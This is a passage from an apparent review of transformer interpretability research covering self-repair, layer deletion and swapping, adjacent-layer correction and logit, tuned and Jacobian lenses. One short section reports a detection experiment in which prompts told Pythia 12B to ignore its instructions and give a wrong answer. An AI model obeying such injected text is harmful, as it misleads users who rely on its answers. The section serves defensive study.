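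*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that a good replacement for an MLP should copy its outputs accurately, explain the model's behaviour on its own, and respond to disturbances as the original does. Simplifying a circuit until people can understand it can also reduce its faithfulness. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that circuits of about 100 features explain most of how Pythia-70M, a very small model, makes verbs agree with their subjects, but the smaller circuits that researchers interpreted had a faithfulness score of only 0.21.

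The original graphs also could not explain how an induction head chooses where to attend, because the method fixes attention weights. When Ameisen and colleagues tried the "Aunt Sally" example on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph linked the first "Sally" to the answer but did not show why the model attended there. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this by explaining attention weights through interactions between features. The OpenMOSS group has since replaced attention as well as MLPs with interpretable components, and Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, can generate these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

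### Self-repair

Researchers often decide which components belong in a circuit by ablating them, but the results can be badly misleading because of self-repair, in which later components change their output and compensate for the loss of an earlier one. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads, which supply most of the answer, the logit gap fell by only 5% because other heads started copying the name instead. The researchers called these heads backup name movers and included eight of them in the circuit.

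McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use a toy model to show that a small ablation effect can have two causes. An early component has output x, which normally equals the input u. A later component adds f, and the final output is

y = x + f(x, u)

With erasure, f = −x, so the later component always cancels the earlier one. With self-repair, f is 0 when x = u and equals u otherwise. For u = 2:

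| | Ordinary run | After setting x to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | x = 2, f = −2, y = 0 | x = 0, f = 0, y = 0 |
| Self-repair | x = 2, f = 0, y = 2 | x = 0, f = 2, y = 2 |

Ablating x leaves y unchanged under both erasure and self-repair. To tell them apart, a researcher has to look at f in the ordinary run, where f is active under erasure and zero under self-repair.

McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 32 layers. On 1,209 factual prompts, they ablated each layer in turn by replacing its output with outputs from other prompts. When they ablated an attention layer in the middle of the network, later layers made up about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit. In some cases, one later attention layer made up much of the drop. In others, MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less. For ablations at layer 23, this change in the MLPs accounted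 for nearly all of the recovery.

Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still shows self-repair, so dropout cannot be necessary, though it may have contributed in GPT-2.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the work to single heads and ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

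Part of the repair involves no later head or MLP. Removing a head usually shortens the final stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and magnifies everything that remains. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and no later layer responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this as a rough indication. It may be too high because they set negative values to zero before averaging.

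They also found that a few MLP neurons often did much of the repair, typically by erasing less. In Llama-7B, the neuron that helped most in the final MLP made up for at least 10% of one head's effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined. But that layer has 11,008 neurons, and the largest of so many fluctuating values will often look large. The neurons also differed between prompts, and many smaller changes cancelled out.

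### Refinement or backup components

Rushing and Nanda suggest that iterative refinement would make self-repair unsurprising. If each layer reduces the error in the current estimate, later layers can correct the error left by removing one contribution. In the name-copying example, the stream would still contain the signal that a name needs copying, and the next head able to copy it would respond to that signal.

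Some of their experiments fit this account. Backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, with nothing ablated. These heads began to copy names when the researchers gave them the stream that the name movers normally receive. Some heads contributed less when the researchers added each head's own output to its input, as if the output marked the task as done. Other heads contributed more, which is harder to reconcile with error correction. Rezaei Balef and colleagues likewise count self-repair as support for iterative inference, although they describe iterative inference and the circuit view as hypotheses that do not compete.

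A defender of circuits can accept these results and describe the backup heads as part of a larger circuit, in which they copy the name if no earlier head has done so. Wang and colleagues anticipated this with an example of two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer alone. Their completeness test should find both.

Adding a fourth block to the worked network shows why the two readings are hard to separate. Suppose this block subtracts 3 from a whenever a is positive and b is at least 1. In an ordinary run, a is −1 after block 3, so the fourth block does nothing. If a researcher removes block 3, a reaches 2 and the fourth block brings it back to exactly −1. If the researcher removes block 1 instead, the fourth block overshoots, taking a from 0.5 to −2.5. When B is correct, the fourth block corrects an error, as refinement predicts, and it is also a named component that acts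 under a definite condition, as the circuit view predicts.

Not all the measured mechanisms of repair after ablation support the refinement view. Repair through normalisation is a side effect of rescaling. Repair also occurs when a later component that normally erases part of an earlier component's output erases less of it after the ablation. This shows that the later component was already responding to the earlier one, as components in a circuit do. The refinement view also has difficulty explaining why some components are not replaced when ablated. Rushing and Nanda report, from informal observation, that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be repaired. Ablation cannot settle whether blocks partly cancel their predecessors' output in ordinary runs, as adjacent-layer correction would require.

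Self-repair causes limited problems for circuit research in practice. Rushing and Nanda note that a search for a circuit only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and partial repair rarely hides the most important. The search is less reliable for borderline components and for narrow tasks where repair is nearly complete, as with the name movers. Path patching and holding normalisation fixed both reduce the distortion. A large ablation effect shows that the output depends on a component, at least in the altered network, but a component with a small effect may still have contributed to the original output.

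## Experiments that tell the three views apart

The three views lead to different expectations about what happens when researchers remove blocks, reorder them or measure their effects on one another.

| Test | Iterative refinement | Path ensemble | Circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a block | Mild damage, because later blocks correct the error | Mild damage, because many paths bypass the block | Severe damage if an active circuit needs the block, otherwise little |
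| Swapping neighbours | Mild damage, because neighbours do similar work | Mild damage, because order matters little | Damage only if one of the two reads what the other writes |
| Dependence between blocks | Each block responds to the error left by earlier ones | Weak | Strong between a few specific pairs, which may be far apart |
| Similarity of neighbouring states | High | High | No definite prediction |

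Deleting a block distinguishes the three views least, because each can explain why a model survives the loss. Supporters of refinement can credit corrections by later blocks. Supporters of path ensembles can point to the surviving paths, as Veit and colleagues did for image networks. Supporters of circuits can say that the test text did not need that block, or that self-repair hid the damage.

### Deleting and swapping transformer layers

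Belrose and colleagues repeated the deletion experiment on transformers in an appendix to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. Only the first layer was crucial. Removing any other single layer barely raised perplexity.

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested both deleting and reordering layers, using a million tokens of varied text and four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each layer, they ran the model once with that layer removed and once with it swapped with the next one. They compared the predictions with those of the unaltered model, using measures that included KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ.

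Without retraining, the altered models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. The middle layers tolerated both deletion and swapping well, and swapping neighbouring layers did less damage than deleting one. Changing the first layer was catastrophic in every model. Lad and colleagues suggest that this layer works as an extension of the embedding, so without it all the later layers receive unfamiliar input. Swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful in some models, though GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

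These results are averages over ordinary text, so a circuit that matters for only a few tokens would barely affect them. The results also depend heavily on the task. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that early layers matter most for retrieval and for the probability a model gives to text, while middle and deep layers are essential for reasoning and for generating answers. Csordás and colleagues note that earlier studies of skipped and reordered layers all found models generally robust to these changes, except in mathematics.

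### What a harmless swap shows

Lad and colleagues found that swapping layers had only a mild effect. They took this as a sign that some layers commute, meaning that they give the same result in either order, but called for more experiments. The worked network shows why the mild effect of swaps is weak evidence against circuits.

| Order of blocks | Final a | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (original) | −1 | B |
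| 2, 1, 3 | −1 | B |
| 1, 3, 2 | −1 | B |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.5 | A |

Swapping either pair of neighbours leaves the output unchanged, even though blocks 1 and 3 form a circuit, because block 1 still runs before block 3. Exchanging blocks 1 and 3 breaks the circuit. In a model with dozens of layers, the layers in a circuit are often several places apart, so swapping neighbours often leaves them in the same order.

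Swaps should also be milder than deletions in any network whose updates are small. If J_1 and J_2 are the derivatives of two neighbouring blocks' updates, swapping the blocks changes their combined output by approximately

J_2 f_1 − J_1 f_2

This difference contains only each block's response to the other's update. Deleting block 1 removes both f_1 and block 2's response to it.

*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) distinguishes swapping two layers from replacement, which means copying one layer's weights over another's. Replacement tests whether the two layers do the same job. In the worked network, swapping blocks 2 and 3 has no effect, but copying block 3 over block 2 changes the final value of *a* to −5, and copying block 2 over block 3 changes it to 3.

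In every pair of layers that Garcia tested, swapping the layers did no more damage than replacing one with the other, and in two Pythia models the gap between swapping and replacement grew during training. Models differed greatly in how well their layers could replace one another. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing a layer with its neighbour gave a KL divergence below 0.10 for 22 of the 23 pairs, even in the worse direction. In Qwen3-8B, the average was 1.13 over the 32 neighbouring pairs that gave finite results. Neighbouring layers are therefore nearly interchangeable in GPT-2 Medium, as refinement predicts, but much less so in Qwen3-8B. Even in GPT-2 Medium, a low divergence might only mean that the model barely needs a layer at that depth.

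Reordering the whole network does more harm. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) reports tests on tabular transformers, which predict labels for rows of a table. Accuracy averaged over 60 datasets was 0.806 with the learned order, 0.650 after shuffling all the layers and 0.682 after reversing them. The overall order clearly matters in these models. But a shuffled layer receives input from an unfamiliar depth, which could also hurt a refining network or an ensemble, so the result is weaker evidence for circuits than it might seem.

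### Four proposed stages of inference

Lad and colleagues combined their deletion results with other measurements and proposed that language models work in four stages:

1. Detokenization. Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention heads in these layers look mainly at the few tokens just before the current one.
2. Feature engineering. The next layers work out meaning from context. A simple classifier trained on the stream was best at telling whether a word such as "bank" had the same sense in two sentences when it read the middle layers, although the unembedding still gave very uncertain predictions there.
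3. Prediction ensembling. From about the middle of the network, neurons appear that raise the logits of particular tokens. They are most common at around 85% of the depth.
4. Residual calibration. In the last few layers, neurons that lower the logits of particular tokens outnumber those that raise them.

The name of the last stage comes from the NeurIPS 2025 version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, which also describes the scheme as a hypothesis. An earlier version called that stage "residual sharpening". Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer may belong to several stages and that individual tokens may follow different routes.

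We cannot use the scheme to decide between the three views because it combines elements of all of them. Its second stage involves refinement, its third involves an ensemble, and its fixed order of stages resembles a large circuit.

In an appendix, Lad and colleagues report a more discriminating test on Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. They swapped two neighbouring layers, then compared a moved layer's output with its own usual output and with that of the layer it replaced. During feature engineering, the outputs of moved MLPs were more like those of the layer they replaced. This is good evidence that neighbouring MLPs do similar work when they receive the same input. In the second half of the network, moved MLPs produced much the same outputs as before, and these were nearly perpendicular to their neighbours' outputs. In these two models, the similarity between neighbours that refinement predicts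 therefore seems to be a feature of the first half.

### How much later layers depend on earlier ones

Csordás and colleagues measured dependence directly by skipping a layer and recording how much each later layer's update changed, relative to that update's usual length. They kept the largest value over all token positions and prompts. Kim and Lim's measure is similar, but Csordás and colleagues also compared distant layers and let the effect of the skip spread through the layers in between. Blocks 1 and 3 of the worked network again score 0.5, while blocks 2 and 3 score 0.

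The main tests used Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K questions, with further checks on other Llama and Qwen models. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network greatly changed the updates of later layers, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. Yet the late layers were about as important as the early ones for predicting the current token. The late layers therefore seem to contribute usefully and mostly independently of one another, as the path ensemble view predicts. If each late layer were correcting the error left by the one before it, skipping one should have changed the next one's update a lot.

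In a second experiment, the researchers skipped a layer at every position up to a chosen point and measured the effects only at later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. The skip can affect later positions only through attention, so the late layers appear to produce little that later tokens reuse.

Csordás and colleagues also removed one layer's update from the input of a single later layer, without letting the change spread any further. They found a sparse pattern of strongly connected pairs of layers, some far apart. Some connections ran between token positions, as in an induction head. This pattern fits the circuit view, and a test that swaps neighbouring layers would miss much of it.

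The contrast between early and late layers also appears in models of protein sequences. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applies the skipping test to these models and finds that skipping early layers usually changes later computation more than skipping late ones does. One model, ESM3, was a partial exception, because skipping layers in its first half also had fairly small effects.

Ten questions from one dataset are a small sample. Taking the maximum exaggerates the typical dependence between layers, and it can still miss a connection that none of the ten questions uses. Because the stream's norm grows with depth, removing a late update barely changes the direction of the next layer's input, so that layer may show little response even if it would react strongly to a larger change.

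The late layers are also only relatively independent. Kim and Lim found that, in smaller models, removing a layer changed its neighbour's update by more than half the update's length on average. This average covers the whole network, so the effect may be smaller in the second half, but it shows that layers in general are not nearly independent.

### Whether harder problems use more layers

A problem that takes several steps of reasoning might be expected to use more layers, since each step needs the result of the one before. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score:

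d = Σ l e_l / Σ e_l

Here e_l is the average effect of skipping layer l on the updates of later layers at later tokens. The score is the average layer number weighted by e_l, so it rises when late layers matter more. It did not rise with difficulty level in MATH, a set of competition problems, or with the number of steps in MQuAKE, a set of questions that chain facts together. The test used 20 examples for each difficulty level and each number of steps.

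They also trained linear maps to predict the states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth. This suggests that the larger model spreads similar computation over more layers rather than adding new kinds of computation at the end.

A flat depth score is evidence that models don't use extra layers for extra steps, but we can learn little from it about whether circuits exist. A circuit like the one Lindsey and colleagues traced from Dallas to Texas to Austin has only a few steps and could fit within the first half of a network. The architecture also doesn't force models to use the same depth for everything. Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics problems used more of their depth for later steps in a calculation.

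Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the work to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They included versions trained to produce long chains of reasoning. They defined effective depth as the layer at which a model stops composing new features and starts adjusting its prediction, and located it in three ways:

- the layer at which updates stop pointing against the stream, on average, and start pointing along it
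- the layer at which the KL divergence between the current guess and the final prediction falls below half its maximum
- the layer at which the five most likely tokens in the current guess first overlap with the final five by more than 30%

The researchers concluded that effective depth, as a share of all layers, stays roughly constant across model sizes. It was also no greater in the reasoning models, which suggests that these models improve by producing more tokens rather than by computing more deeply for each one. Effective depth did not rise consistently from HellaSwag, a test of everyday understanding, to GSM8K and then to AIME, a much harder mathematics contest. On the first measure, it was three to five layers deeper for GSM8K than for HellaSwag in all three 14-billion-parameter models, but no deeper for AIME than for GSM8K.

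The measures disagree too much for the absolute numbers to mean much. For the base 32-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the first measure gives an effective depth of 73% of the network and the third gives 94%. For the smallest reasoning model, which has 28 layers, the second measure places the effective depth at layer 1 and the third at layer 23 on the same questions. Hu, Zhou and Zhang acknowledge this instability.

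*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports some contrary evidence from GPT-2 and Pythia models finetuned on a task that requires reasoning about relations. The models finetuned with the fewest restrictions reached plausible answers earlier on easier cases and used more layers to combine information on harder ones. Models finetuned to preserve their general language ability did not reach plausible answers earlier on easier cases. The safest conclusion is that ordinary pretraining produces little adaptive use of depth on the tasks tested so far, but training on a specific task can produce more.

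### Why neighbouring states look alike

Neighbouring residual stream states are often very similar. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) show in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* that addition alone would make them similar, so the similarity does not by itself show that the layers between them do little or only refine an answer.

Their "effective depth" is a different quantity from the one that Hu, Zhou and Zhang measured. It estimates how many distinct states the stream passes through:

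D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k))

The sum runs over every distance k from 1 to L − 1, and ρ(k) is the average similarity of states k layers apart. The similarity score, CKA, ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when inputs that have similar states at one layer also have similar states at the other. It ignores rotation and overall scale. D equals L if all the states are unrelated and 1 if they are all the same.

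If the layers' updates are unrelated and equally large, the state after layer m is the state after an earlier layer l plus m − l unrelated updates, and the CKA between the two states is l/m. Layers 1 and 2 then have a similarity of 0.5, but layers 31 and 32 have a similarity of 0.97, even though layer 32 adds as much new material as any other layer.

For each layer m, the similarities to all the earlier layers add up to (1 + 2 + … + (m − 1))/m, or (m − 1)/2. Adding these sums over all the layers makes the denominator of D equal to (L + 1)/2, and therefore

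D = 2L / (L + 1)

This reference value is always below 2. A 32-layer network would score 1.94 even if no layer repeated another's computation.

Gahtan and colleagues measured D in sixteen language models, using 10,000 passages of text for each. Fifteen scored 20% to 44% below the reference value. The exception, Gemma 3 12B, also fell below it once the researchers corrected for a few tokens with unusually large states. They then repeated the measurement on models with random weights. The values below are their published ratios multiplied by the number of layers.

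| Model | Layers | Reference value | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 40 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 32 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 64 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Training raises the score in some models and lowers it in others, but an untrained network gets a similarly low score. A low score therefore cannot show that a trained model has unused layers.

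The shortfall below the reference value does carry some information, because similarity between the updates largely explained it and differences in their size did not. But the similarity is hard to interpret because CKA ignores sign. Two consecutive layers' updates would have a CKA of 1 whether the second repeated the first or exactly cancelled it.

Garcia's pruning results also show that similar states are a poor guide to which layers can be removed with little harm. In Qwen3-8B, removing the layer ranked most redundant by CKA raised perplexity by 9.6%, while removing the one chosen by the swap test raised it by 2.5%. With three layers removed, the increases were 24.3% and 10.2%. Similar states do not help to choose between the refinement and ensemble views either, since both predict them.

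### Layers that correct their neighbours

The direction of the updates is more informative. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) computed the cosine between the updates of every pair of layers and averaged it over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the updates of neighbouring layers had negative cosines, averaging about −0.2 and reaching −0.4. Updates from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or positively aligned. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of each network. It was absent in GPT-2 and Phi, possibly because of dropout.

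Patrawala and colleagues call this a correction mechanism. Unlike self-repair, adjacent-layer correction happens without any ablation. A cosine of −0.2 is far from chance in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, where the cosine of two random vectors has a standard deviation of about 0.016. But if two neighbouring updates have the same length, the later one cancels only 20% of the earlier one. That cancellation accounts for just 4% of the later update's squared length, so most of what the later layer writes does something else.

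The mechanism is learned during training. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it 5% of the way through, but it appeared in the middle layers by 21% and then strengthened and spread. MLPs seem to carry out most of the correction, since their outputs tend to oppose both the attention output just before them and the previous layer's MLP output. In Llama 3.1 8B, corrections were more common on numbers, punctuation and line breaks than on ordinary words, and became more frequent later in a text. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the mechanism helps with tokens whose meaning depends on context.

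A negative cosine does not prove that one layer responds to another. In the worked network, block 3's update points exactly opposite to block 2's (cosine −1), but block 3 reads only b and would write the same vector whatever block 2 did. To test for a response, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's update by factors from 0 to 2 before passing the stream to the next layer. The next layer's opposition grew roughly in line with the size of the update. When they removed the update, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the missing update, which resembles self-repair. This is good evidence that the later layer responds to what the earlier one wrote, but it does not show that the later layer can identify the source, because its input is the sum of all previous updates.

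They also used the Jacobian of the later layer's update to find which parts of the earlier update the later layer corrects. They symmetrized the Jacobian by averaging it with its transpose, then looked at the 50 eigenvectors along which the earlier update was strongest. Where correction was present, the eigenvalues clustered near −1, which they read as full cancellation, and near 0.5, which they read as reinforcement. Where it was absent, the eigenvalues clustered near 0. The later layer therefore scales back only part of the earlier update.

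The claim of full cancellation needs more caution. The 50 directions can account for as little as 15% of the earlier update's variance. Making the matrix symmetric also keeps only the part of the response that lies along the original direction. Block 3 of the worked network reads b and writes to a, so after a nudge of (1, 1), it leaves the change in b intact and turns the change in a from 1 to −0.5. By this method, the block "corrects" 75% of the nudge, so an ordinary circuit step can look like partial deletion. This matters for real models too, since Fernando and Guitchounts found that the derivatives of Llama 3.1 8B's updates are far from symmetric.

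To explain the results, Patrawala and colleagues propose that one layer writes several candidate features and the next uses context to remove the wrong ones. At the "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". They did not test this hypothesis.

Adjacent-layer correction counts most against the claim that paths depend little on one another, because in the scaling test a layer changes its update when its neighbour's update changes. It counts less against Liu and colleagues' averaging account. If neighbouring layers' errors had a correlation of −0.2 and all other pairs were uncorrelated, the combined squared error would be about 40% smaller but would still fall in proportion to 1/L.

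The negative cosines also count against a smooth path through depth, and they rule out the simplest form of refinement, in which every layer moves the stream a little further towards one target. The layers could still refine the current guess in the sense of lowering the loss, by removing a wrong candidate or partly reversing a step that went too far.

Correction is compatible with circuits, since a component that reads specific content and deletes it is a circuit component. But correction makes circuits harder to study. A feature found after one layer may be partly gone after the next, so a component's direct effect on the logits can overstate its final contribution. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this is one reason for the success of cross-layer transcoders, whose features can represent both a proposal and its later removal.

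Llama 3.1 8B has the correction mechanism and also tolerates swaps. Garcia found that replacing one of its layers with a neighbour did little damage, and that swapping neighbours did even less. A layer that runs before its neighbour cannot remove what the neighbour is about to write, but this may do little damage because the correction is small. Undoing a correction that cancels a fifth of one update should usually do much less damage than losing the whole update. Lad and colleagues' swap experiments are not a good test of whether a model can have both properties, since they used GPT-2, which lacks the mechanism, and Pythia, which was not among the seven families.

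## Decoding an answer from intermediate layers

A block can partly erase what the block before it wrote, so the stream partway through a network is not just an unfinished copy of the final stream. Researchers still want to know which answer is forming there. To find out, they use a lens, which turns the stream into scores over the vocabulary. Every lens has to put something in place of the updates that later blocks have yet to add:

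h_L − h_l = f_(l+1) + f_(l+2) + … + f_L

### What replaces the remaining blocks

Let U be the unembedding, including its normalisation. The three main lenses apply U to different versions of the stream after block l.

| Lens | Scores | Replacement for the remaining updates |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | U(h_l) | Nothing |
| Tuned lens | U(A_l h_l + c_l) | An affine function of the stream (a matrix times the stream, plus a constant vector), trained to reproduce the model's output |
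| Jacobian lens | U(J_l h_l) | The later blocks' average response to small changes in the stream |

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 and found that the predictions decoded from GPT-2's intermediate layers moved fairly steadily towards its final prediction. The logit lens needs no training and is the simplest of the readings that jet expansions can produce. It assumes that a middle layer stores a word along the same direction as the last layer.

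The tuned lens, from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, drops that assumption. Belrose and colleagues froze the model and trained a separate matrix A_l and constant c_l for each layer. Each matrix started as the identity, and training minimised the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final one. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or roughly 66 million tokens in total. The target was the model's own output rather than the correct next token, so training did not push the lens to learn things that the model had not.

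Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Its matrix is an average of Jacobians:

J_l = average of ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(l,t)

The average covers 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each and, within each passage, every pair of positions t and t′ with t′ ≥ t. A Jacobian from a single passage mixes the model's general tendency to output a word with effects specific to that passage, and averaging is meant to keep only the general tendency. Because the average includes later positions, the lens can also show words that the model might output later.

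The recipe varies slightly in practice. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) note in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the published code sums over later positions and skips the first 16 positions of each passage, where the stream has unusual statistics. For passages of equal length, the sum differs from an average over all pairs of positions only by a constant factor, which the final normalisation removes. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, Gurnee and colleagues measured the effect on the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the readings noisier. Sample size matters less, since a lens averaged over ten passages already beat the other two in their tests.

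### The worked network under each lens

In the worked network, the score to decode is a, which is positive for answer A and negative for answer B. Block 2 adds 1 to a, and block 3 subtracts 1.5 times the doubled b, so the final score is a − 3b + 1, where a and b are the starting values.

| Blocks completed | State (a, b) | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | Exact affine map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 − 3 + 1 = −1 |
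| 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 − 3 + 1 = −1 |
| 2 | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The logit lens gives A as the answer until the last block reverses it. The Jacobian lens gives B from the start because it includes the effect b will have in block 3, but its score is off by 1 until block 2 has run because a derivative does not capture a constant that a block adds. The affine map includes a constant term, so it gives the correct final score at every depth.

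The most accurate lens is therefore the least informative about what happens between the first block and the last, because its reading never changes even though every block changes the state. The reading may not even depend on the state. If every training input started at (1, 1), a lens with A_l set to zero and a constant of −1 would fit perfectly.

None of the lenses shows b itself. This network's vocabulary contains only A and B, so b appears only as support for B. A language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and one of them may name an intermediate result.

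### What the three views lead us to expect

If blocks refine one estimate, the stream should decode into a readable guess after most blocks, and the guess should improve with depth. On the path ensemble view, the stream after block l is a partial sum with no natural stopping point. The sum could favour a wrong answer until a late block adds a large term, as the logit lens readings do in the worked network. On the circuit view, the middle of the network may hold intermediate results rather than guesses at the output, such as "spider" when the question is how many legs a web-spinning animal has.

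The choice of lens affects which of these patterns a researcher finds. A tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output from every layer, so its readings will look like successive guesses even if the model is computing something else at that layer. Its accuracy should also rise with depth in almost any network, because fewer unknown updates remain. Belrose and colleagues found that perplexity fell with each layer and interpreted this as iterative inference, but the trend is weak evidence for that when the lens is trained this way.

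### Where the logit lens fails

The logit lens works much better on some model families than on others. On one passage, Belrose and colleagues used it on GPT-Neo-2.7B and got no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the current input token.

The lens also systematically favours some tokens. To measure this bias, researchers averaged the lens's probabilities over many positions and compared the result with the same average for the model's output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the same measure gives 0.0068 bits between the outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B. With a bias this large, a change in the top guess between layers may mean that the lens has become less biased, rather than that the model has gained evidence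 for the new answer.

One reason the final unembedding can decode earlier layers incorrectly is that it is suited to the last layer, and the directions a model uses drift with depth. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance of the residual stream at different layers of Pythia 12B and found that it became less similar the further apart the layers were. Layer 4 also introduced two dimensions with such high variance that they dominated the comparison until the researchers removed them.

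These failures affect the idiom experiments by Brothers and colleagues, who read GPT-2 XL with the logit lens. The lens works reasonably well on the GPT-2 family, and bias alone would not readily explain a loss that falls almost continuously. But "fish" remains the top guess for a long run of layers after "every cloud has a silver", and this may reflect the lens more than any candidate answer in the model.

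### What training a lens adds

The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens, and lower perplexity on every model family that Belrose and colleagues tried, with models of up to 20 billion parameters. Its readings were also more useful for other tasks. In one test, the researchers took multiple-choice questions and added text telling Pythia 12B to ignore its instructions and print a wrong answer. They recorded the probability of each option at every layer and gave these probabilities to a standard outlier detector fitted only on normal questions.

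The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for four of the nine tasks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The last column gives results for a method that measures how unusual the stream is at the middle layer, without using a lens.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Middle-layer stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
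| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

The tuned lens usually beat the logit lens, but the method without a lens did at least as well as the tuned lens on eight of the nine tasks. Detecting these attacks therefore mostly didn't require decoding the stream into words.

A second test used prediction depth, the number of layers after which the top guess stops changing. The model tended to settle later in training on questions with a greater prediction depth. This correlation was stronger with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on 8 of 11 tasks. On QNLI, a task about whether a sentence answers a question, the correlation was 0.41 with the tuned lens and −0.10 with the logit lens.

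Gurnee and colleagues later found a flaw in the tuned lens's early readings. In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the trained matrix A_l was close to the identity, and removing the constant c_l made the predictions almost the same as the logit lens's. The tuned lens's early advantage thus came from c_l, which is the same for every input, much like the constant of −1 in the worked network.

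This constant may partly explain Gupta and colleagues' finding that most early guesses in Pythia 6.9B are very common tokens. A lens that can extract little from an early layer does best by predicting tokens in proportion to how often they occur, so some of those guesses may come from the lens's training rather than from the model.

### Unspoken steps on the way to an answer

The lenses differ most clearly when a model has to work out something it does not say. One of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts required Sonnet 4.5 to identify Mars and then give its colour. With the Jacobian lens, the top token was first "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but produced meaningless fragments before about 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% onwards, with "Mars" ranked below it at some layers.

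Six sets of prompts were used to test whether each lens could recover known intermediate concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. A lens counted as recovering a concept if the concept was among its top k tokens at any layer, and the overall score combined results for many values of k. The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. It beat the logit lens modestly on two-step factual questions and word associations, and substantially on the other four sets, which included arithmetic and rhymes. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing for associations and rhymes, where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

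The order reversed when the lenses were used to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worst, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the network. So a lens that predicts the output well can be poor at showing the steps that lead to it. All three lenses converged in the last few layers, as the residual stream shifted to representing the next token.

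The readings on these prompts fit the circuit view better than the other two. "Mars" is an intermediate step toward "red" rather than a poor guess at it, and the loss on "red" doesn't measure whether the model has found "Mars". In Claude Opus 4.5, the Jacobian lens gave a similar sequence for "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". First 21 reached the top rank, then 42 about 8% of the network's depth later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers.

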